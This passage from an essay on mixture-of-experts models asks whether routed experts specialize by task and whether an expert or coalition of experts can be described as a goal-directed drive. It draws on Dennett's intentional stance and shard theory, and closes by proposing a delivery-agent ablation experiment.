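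Neither of the networks that had to learn the division found the correct one reliably. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules. One measure of this problem is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

where R is the number of rules. If four modules share the work equally, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one is never active, it is 1. Collapse and poor specialization both grew worse with more rules.

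Even the label-only network failed, although its gate received only the name of the rule and a simple table from rules to modules would have solved the problem. Mittal and colleagues proved that the network could represent that table, but gradient training didn't find it. The gate has to learn where to send examples while the modules are still learning what to do with them, and chance events early in training can leave one module covering two rules. These networks blended their modules' outputs and had no load balancing, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy.

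Load balancing didn't solve the problem in a language-like test. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, built sentences from factual relations, such as which country a city is in. They proved that a one-layer mixture can give every relation its own expert. When they trained such models, however, tasks and experts didn't line up clearly, with or without load balancing. They lined up only when the team added a loss that named the correct expert for each token:

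routing loss = −average of log(probability of the named expert)

The three kinds of training gave similar accuracy, so good performance isn't evidence that a model has divided its tasks among its experts.

### How separate do the parts have to be?

The experts in a language model share a residual stream, which might let them communicate too much for their functions to stay separate. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how communication affects specialization in a network small enough to control completely. It has two modules of 25 neurons, and in the main experiment each module sees a different handwritten digit. The network must report one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating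 whether that digit is odd or even.

The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network could use. A standard score for structural separation is then

Q = (1 − p) ÷ (2(1 + p))

The modularity measure Q ranges from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two modules with no connections between them. With a tenth of the possible connections between the modules, or about 63 of 625 in each direction, Q is 0.9 ÷ 2.2 = 0.41, which is very modular by the usual standards.

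Béna and Goodman measured function by testing how well they could read each digit from each module, how much performance fell when they switched a module off, and how far its activity depended on one digit. All three measures showed weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), they found that two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means using less than 1 percent of the possible connections.

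Modules also specialized less when the two digits tended to match, because identifying one digit then revealed much about the other. They specialized less when both modules received both digits, too. In that case, they specialized mainly when a single module was too small to recognize both digits alone.

Specialization could change while the network processed a single example. Modules that started out specialized became much less so as soon as they exchanged information over many connections.

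A mixture layer resembles the version with shared inputs, since any of its experts can receive any token's full hidden state. The comparison is loose, because the router sends most tokens to only a few experts, and experts in the same layer don't exchange messages directly. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that dividing a layer into experts will separate their functions.

### Functional groups without built-in modules

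A network can also have functional groups of weights when its design contains no modules. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for such groups in ordinary networks. They froze a trained network's weights and searched for a mask that would switch off all the weights except those needed for one function. They found weights that mattered for particular functions, but the networks often failed to reuse the same weights when applying the same operation to different inputs, so the groups weren't general-purpose parts that the network could recombine.

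*MoEfication*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), converted trained dense language models into mixture-of-experts models. The researchers grouped neurons in each feed-forward network that tended to be active together, then added routers to choose among the groups. The converted models kept more than 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward parameters. Much of the selectivity that routers provide was already present in the dense models, although a group of neurons that are active together need not have an identifiable function.

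Later research examined knowledge circuits, small sets of attention heads and neurons that handle particular facts in a dense model. Nandakumar and colleagues, who use the term, proved that a one-layer dense transformer can hold many factual tasks, each in its own small circuit. Like their result about experts, the proof shows that this arrangement is possible but does not establish that training will produce it.

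These findings also undermine the reverse inference, that a model without modules has no separate functions. If that inference fails, we can infer as little about a model's functions from a dense design as from a mixture. Anyone looking for functional parts in either kind of model has to test what the parts do.

### Experts in agents that learn several tasks

Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, put a mixture layer into reinforcement learning agents that each learned a single Atari game. In one type of agent, going from one expert to eight raised scores by about 20 percent, while making the ordinary layer eight times as wide lowered them by about 40 percent. Each task in reinforcement learning comes with its own reward, so experts that specialized by task might also specialize by goal, but with only one game per agent, these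 experts had no separate tasks to divide.

The best version used soft routing, in which each expert receives weighted averages of all the tokens (vectors that each describe one part of the screen). Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, later found that one larger expert did about as well as several. Most of the benefit came from keeping the tokens separate instead of joining them into one long vector. They saw no evidence that the experts specialized, though they judged this from game scores, not from what each expert computed.

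In *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with three experts on simplified versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Asterix. In the most successful design, each expert was a complete network. They either assigned one expert to each game or let a soft router learn how to use the experts.

| Agent learning all three games together | Average score |
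|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.63 |
| One expert assigned to each game | 0.70 |
| Learned soft router | 0.70 |
| Learned soft router with pressure toward even use | 0.72 |

The learned routers tended to specialize. Pressure to use the experts evenly reduced this specialization without hurting the scores, so the agents' success didn't depend on specialization. In a different design with mixtures of experts in all three layers, forcing one expert per game in the last layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.56 for learned routing throughout.

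Fixed assignments helped much more when the agent learned the games one after another in long blocks. They averaged 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the soft router and 0.46 for the ordinary network. An expert reserved for Space Invaders keeps what it has learned while another expert learns Breakout.

Later results are also mixed on whether experts come to match tasks. In *WiSDoM* (2026), an agent that manages mobile networks had six experts. Two clearly favored particular groups of tasks, three were generalists, and the router seldom chose the sixth. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a training objective that pushes the router to send similar tasks to the same expert and different tasks to different ones. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a router can learn, without labels, to send each task to its own experts. That argument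 applies to an idealized setting, and the trained models of Mittal and of Nandakumar show that the matching can easily fail.

### Why a function isn't yet an end

Even a perfect match between experts and tasks would not support the second inference. The fixed assignment in the three-game agent is the most favorable case, because each expert is a whole network that learns from one game's reward and so arguably has its own lasting standard of success. But the agent never plays Breakout and Asterix at the same time, so a difference in goals never leads the experts to favor different actions. The router only has to identify the current game. Choosing between the experts would become arbitration if a single agent had to earn both rewards in the same environment, like the robots whose modules had their own rewards.

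There is less reason to attribute a goal to an expert in a language model, because it has no reward of its own. Deleting EMO's health experts should make the model less able to do tasks that draw on medical knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the model had stopped caring about anyone's health. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest disabling the experts associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children. That could be a useful safeguard, but it would work by making the model less able to produce such text, whatever its goals were.

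EMO's training might produce a router that responds to a text's purpose, which is unlikely in standard mixtures. Balancing the load within each text discourages a router from responding to whatever the whole text has in common, which could include its purpose. EMO's pool rule instead encourages the router to respond to what the whole text has in common, and some of EMO's token groups correspond to spam, which differs from other writing in purpose as well as vocabulary. To count as a drive, experts that help a model predict spam would also have to push it toward selling things when the user had asked for something else. Researchers could test this by forcing those experts to be active on unrelated requests and checking whether the answers turned into advertisements or just got worse.

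## Is it useful to describe an expert as wanting something?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can reasonably say a system wants something if saying so predicts its behavior better, or with less effort, than other descriptions do. This test doesn't require consciousness or any particular inner structure. A whole language model often passes it, but a single expert doesn't seem to, because a plain description of what the expert computes is just as short and predicts just as much.

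### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would work it out from the state of the circuits. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as intended. Neither is practical against a good program. The player does better to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has.

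Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. The same person could use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to reprogram it and the physical stance to repair it. He doesn't claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance is most useful when a system can reach the same end by different means. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If someone moves the bar an inch farther away, a law about the mouse's movements predicts that it will take four steps and jab at the air, while someone who thinks the mouse wants food expects it to take a fifth step.

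*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea of a simpler description more exact. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of black bars with nine stray dots, a shorter description gives the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits per position. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. A description can also be useful without listing the exceptions, if its simplicity makes up for occasional errors.

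The intentional stance can save an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett imagines a chess program built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. Predicting the program's next move from that rule would mean calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while predicting it from the intentional stance only means finding a good chess move.

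Describing a whole language model as wanting something can also make its behavior easier to predict. If a coding assistant's program fails a test, we can guess, without calculating the model's outputs, that the assistant will try to fix the program. One expert in OLMoE makes closing braces more likely inside LaTeX formulas. Saying that it "wants formulas to be closed" is no shorter than that description, and it wrongly suggests that the expert would look for another way to close a formula if braces weren't available. The expert computes one fixed function of the hidden state, so any search for another way would have to happen elsewhere in the model.

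Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes the stricter rule that we should speak of thoughts and wants only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would rule out thermostats, and also the bracket-closing expert, since the occasions on which the expert favors a closing brace are already obviously similar.

### Analyzing a mind into simpler agents

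Words such as "decides" and "signals" can make a mechanism seem to contain a small person who decides or reads the signals. Dennett calls the use of such words a "loan of intelligence". A theorist can use them for a while, but eventually has to explain the mechanism without them.

*Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes an earlier account of how to explain the intelligence we assume when we describe part of a system as an agent. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions first divides the job among imaginary agents, such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers. The programmer then divides each agent into less clever ones, until those that remain only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) explains that the philosopher William Lycan called this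 approach homuncular functionalism, from "homunculus", a little man.

*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes Lycan's own example, an invented system for recognizing faces. An analyzer encodes the face, a "librarian" compares the code with stored ones, and a "public relations officer" arranges for the system to say the person's name. The analyzer contains a scanner, the scanner contains a light meter, and the light meter uses light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan thought that purpose is a matter of degree and decreases at each lower level.

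A router belongs at the lowest level of such an analysis. It multiplies, adds and picks the largest numbers, so we can immediately replace "decides" with a description of those operations. An expert does more arithmetic, but of the same simple kind. On Lycan's view, an expert could still have a trace of purpose, as the scanner might.

There are good objections to the claim that an expert is too simple to want anything. Figdor argues in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that parts can have the same capacities as the wholes they belong to. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. Scientists have applied the same mathematical model of learning, which involves anticipating and predicting, to animals and groups of neurons. If Figdor is right, we can't rule out that an expert wants something just because it is a small part of a model.

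Johnson objects that the parts in a functional analysis may not match separate physical parts. A model might have something that works like a cautious subagent even if no expert, or fixed group of experts, corresponds to it.

Dennett later came to think that the original picture was too orderly for brains, and that neurons compete for the energy and raw materials they need. But in a computer, "no circuit risks starving", which Dennett suggests is why people feel that computers can't care about anything. Experts don't risk starving either. An expert that receives no tokens loses only the chance to learn, and load balancing soon routes tokens to it.

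### Two experts and the five tests

The five tests for arbitration among goals give a more specific answer than the general argument about simplicity. This section applies them to the bracket-closing expert and to expert 101 in layer 25 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which responds to words about a reader's knowledge.

| Test | Bracket-closing expert | Reader-knowledge expert |
|---|---|---|
| Own standard | Fails | Fails |
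| Persistence | Shows a lasting habit, not a lasting standard | Not run |
| Conflict | Fails | Not run |
| Reweighting | Not run | Partly run |
| Removal | Not run | Partly run |

Neither expert seems to have its own standard. Both learned from the same loss as the rest of their models. The bracket-closing expert might still work like a thermostat, making a closing brace more likely whenever one is missing and stopping once the formula is closed. Researchers could check this with formulas that differ only in whether a bracket is open. But even a positive result would most likely show a method of predicting correct LaTeX, a standard that every expert shares. The other expert seems to help record what the user asked for, which doesn't give it its own standard either.

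**Persistence.** The bracket-closing expert favors closing braces in many formulas. Islam and colleagues didn't test whether the reader-knowledge expert keeps favoring, say, simple explanations when the user asks for advanced ones.

Experts can favor different tokens without having conflicting ends. One may favor a closing brace where another favors a plus sign, but if both had the right probabilities for the next token, they would favor the same one. To show a conflict involving the reader-knowledge expert, researchers would need to find another expert that favors a different kind of explanation, and show that the disagreement isn't about what the user asked for.

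No one seems to have tried giving the bracket-closing expert more weight. If it simply adds braces, the model should start closing formulas too early, which would be a loss of skill. Giving preference-related experts more weight made an untuned model predict more like the tuned one. But the tuned model was better at following preferences in general, so the change could be a gain in that ability and doesn't show that the model acquired a new preference of its own.

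Herbst and colleagues recommend checking expert labels by ablation (switching a component off to see what changes), but their evidence for the bracket-closing expert comes from measuring its output. Without that expert, the model might leave more formulas unclosed. Islam and colleagues report that the experts they identified are necessary for personalized behavior. We would expect this if the experts help the model follow requests. Removing them would point to a drive only if the model lost a preference of its own but could still follow users' stated preferences.

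### The same behavior from a dense network

There is also a general argument against reading goals from a model's division into experts, which is that a mixture layer is just a wide feed-forward layer with some of its neurons switched off. Herbst and colleagues note that the formula for an expert's neurons applies to dense layers too. Write hᵢ for the neuron values in expert i and Dᵢ for the matrix that turns them into the expert's output. The layer computes

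y = Σ gᵢ Dᵢ hᵢ

If we put all the matrices Dᵢ side by side to make one matrix D, and join all the lists gᵢhᵢ into one long list h, this becomes

y = Dh

This is the last step of an ordinary feed-forward layer. In OLMoE, h has 65,536 entries (1,024 for each of 64 experts), and all but 8,192 of them are zero for any given token because their experts weren't selected. Running all 64 experts and multiplying the outputs of the 56 unselected ones by zero would give the same answer, with eight times as much arithmetic in that part of the layer.

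An ordinary dense network doesn't have routing weights, but it can compute the same scores in one layer and use them to silence neurons in a later one. The match wouldn't be perfect, because a router's selection changes abruptly when two experts' scores cross, while the outputs of most dense networks change smoothly. Enough neurons could confine the mismatch to cases where the scores are almost tied.

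So a dense network can behave like a mixture. If two systems behave the same way, any goal we attribute to one based on its behavior also belongs to the other. Dennett accepts this consequence, since intentional predictions rely on "no particular picture of the system's design". Gessell and De Brigard make the same point about minds, arguing that two systems can work entirely differently inside and still have the same beliefs and desires from the intentional stance.

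The argument is sound, but it concerns the goals of the whole model and doesn't rule out drives inside it. If a group of experts did act as a drive, a group of neurons in the dense copy would do the same thing, and the drive would depend on what those neurons do, not on the boundaries between experts.

One partly correct reply is that layout still matters because it affects how a system generalizes, how it fails and what happens when someone removes a part. Exact copies respond identically to every input, so layout can't make them generalize differently. But two networks that learn from the same data with different layouts may well differ on unfamiliar inputs. Dulberg's modular and undivided agents did, although their training signals also differed, so layout may not have been the cause. In EMO, two models with the same layout responded very differently to losing experts because their training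 differed.

Knowing a model's layout helps predict some failures. Dennett says that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. If a chip breaks, someone who knows which experts it held can predict the damage better than someone who knows only what the model usually tries to do. The layout also makes ablation easier, because researchers can switch off an expert as a unit, whereas in a dense copy they would first have to find the matching neurons.

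These reasons justify studying experts but not attributing desires to them. We can predict that a car will stop when its fuel pump breaks without supposing that the pump wanted the car to move. The reply would support reading experts as drives only if some failure or ablation removed one of the model's goals and left its abilities intact.

### Could many experts act as one drive?

The best remaining case for drives is that they could be coalitions, groups of experts across many layers that together make one kind of outcome more likely. No expert in the group would have to look like a drive on its own. Dennett argues that many small processes can together produce an orderly pattern of beliefs and desires, even when none of them has that order itself.

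A coalition of experts could strongly affect a model's output even if each expert contributed very little. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of beginning a refusal, and one expert in each of 58 layers raises the score of the refusal's first word by 0.05 relative to the alternatives. One such expert would raise the probability only to about 10.5 percent. All 58 would add 2.9 to the score, which would multiply the odds by about 18 and raise the probability to 67 percent. An experiment that removed one expert at a time could easily miss such a coalition.

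The closest existing evidence comes from Islam and colleagues, who matched each preference feature to a small set of experts at each layer and called the results "distinct routing paths". This is far from showing that the experts act as a unit, which would require the whole group to pass the persistence and removal tests.

Routers would also have to select the members of a coalition of experts at the right times, and one router can influence a later one only through the hidden state. An early expert might add a direction associated with caution, and later routers could then select other experts associated with caution. But if attention or a shared expert could add that direction just as well, it might be simpler to treat the direction as the disposition and the experts as some of the parts that respond to it.

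It would also be hard to say which experts belong to which coalition. Lasy and colleagues found that predictions of when an expert would be selected kept improving slowly even beyond about 50 features, so routing depends on many things at once. An expert might help produce caution on one token and process the name of an herb on the next. Two researchers could group the same experts into different coalitions and predict the model's behavior about equally well. Dennett thinks that in cases like this there may be no further fact about which interpretation is correct.

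Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as a theory of human values, also describes competing influences but doesn't tie them to architecture. According to Pope and Turner, rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, gradually producing "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. A baby who tastes juice after reaching for it may develop a shard that favors getting juice when juice is nearby. Another shard might favor staying close to a parent. What the baby does depends on which shards are active and how strongly each affects the decision.

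A shard in a neural network could be spread over attention heads, experts and parts of experts, and it could exist just as well in a dense model. A shard would be a coalition of experts only if its boundaries happened to match theirs, and shard theory gives no particular reason to expect that. If the theory is right about a language model, the model could have competing drives that can't be seen in a routing log.

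### An experiment that could settle it

The following experiment is a proposal. Researchers would train a mixture-of-experts agent to plan deliveries, with one reward for arriving on time and another for keeping the cargo intact. Then they would give it choices in which the two goals conflict:

- The fast road will break 9 glasses. The smooth road will add 2 hours.
- The fast road will break 2 glasses. The smooth road will add 9 hours.

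Both versions would use the same words and numbers, but the first would raise the stakes for the cargo and the second for punctuality. Each would end with the same question about which road to take, and the researchers would compare routing only on the words of that question. The agent would answer with a letter, and the letters would be assigned to the roads at random so that routing differences couldn't merely reflect the word it was about to write.

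Routing will probably change somewhat whenever the earlier text changes, so the comparison needs controls. One set would paraphrase the choice without changing the stakes. Another would swap two irrelevant numbers, such as those of a dock and a truck. If the agent used 90 percent of the same experts after a paraphrase, 88 percent after an irrelevant swap and 75 percent after a change of stakes, the lower overlap in the last case would suggest that routing responds to the conflict.

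The researchers would use half of the scenarios to find the experts selected more often when the stakes for the cargo are higher. In the other half, they would switch off this possible coalition and see whether the agent chose the fast road more often. For comparison, they would also switch off the same number of other experts with the same total routing weight.

They would need to test the agent's skill separately. After the ablation, the agent should still be able to say which road will break fewer glasses and to plan a safe route when explicitly asked for one. If it can't, it might be choosing the fast road only because it no longer understands the danger.

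| Routing when the stakes change | Choices after ablation | Skill after ablation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes no more than in the controls | Not tested | Not tested | The routers aren't arbitrating between these goals |
| Changes more than in the controls | Stay the same | Intact | Routing reflects the conflict, but these experts probably don't settle it |
| Changes more than in the controls | Change | Damaged | The experts supply an ability, and any effect on goals is unclear |
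| Changes more than in the controls | Shift toward speed | Intact | The experts act as a drive to protect the cargo |

The second result would leave some doubt, because other experts might compensate for the missing ones. The researchers could therefore also record which experts were selected in one version of a choice and force the same selections in the other version. If this reversed the agent's decision without changing its understanding of the roads, it would be direct evidence that routing settles the conflict.

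The fourth result would show that experts can be drives, though not that they usually are, because separate rewards make drives more likely to form than ordinary language-model training does. The researchers should also train a dense agent on the same task and look for neurons that pass the same tests. If they found some, the drive to protect the cargo would probably have come from the rewards, not the division into experts.
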